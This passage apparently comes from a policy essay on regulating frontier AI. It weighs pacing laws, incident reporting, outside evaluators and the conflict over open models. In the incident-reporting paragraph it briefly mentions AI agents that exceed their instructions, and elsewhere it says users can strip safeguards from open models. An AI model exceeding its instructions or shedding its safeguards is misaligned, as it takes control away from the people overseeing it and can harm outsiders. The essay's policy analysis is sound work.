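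A law could avoid this by exempting less capable models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter, so the law would not cover some of the models that worry them.

A more serious concern is that a slower race could protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. If every company has to wait the same time, Anthropic's rivals will find it harder to catch up. The October draft is another reason for suspicion, because it would have let companies pay their own evaluators. Amodei's November plan looks stricter, and he now says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic's stake in the plan is a good reason for someone else to choose the evaluators and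 decide which models the law covers, though it does not make the plan a bad one.

### Shared measures and real conflicts

Incident reporting would help with both familiar harms and loss of control. OpenAI decides what to publish about propagandists who use its models, and Anthropic decided how to describe its own hacking incidents. If the law required companies to report serious cases in a standard form, researchers could count both AI-assisted frauds and agents that exceed their instructions. Amodei says the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

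Outside testing would also serve both purposes, though not equally well. An outside evaluator working inside an AI company could check whether a new model attacks outsiders and whether an update has made a chatbot more politically one-sided. But the evaluator could not see how employers configure hiring software based on that model, or which applicants the software rejects. Governments would still need to audit employers and their suppliers, and these audits would compete with model testing for money and skilled staff.

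The two views conflict most over open models. People who fear loss of control have reason to restrict the most capable ones, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. But fewer open models would leave employers and voters more dependent on a few companies, which would make shared errors more likely and give each company more power to slant what people read. The two views conflict less over faked sexual images, because open image models make that harm worse. Testing before release could reduce the conflict, because models that passed could still be open. Some conflict would remain, because users can often remove the safeguards that helped a model pass.
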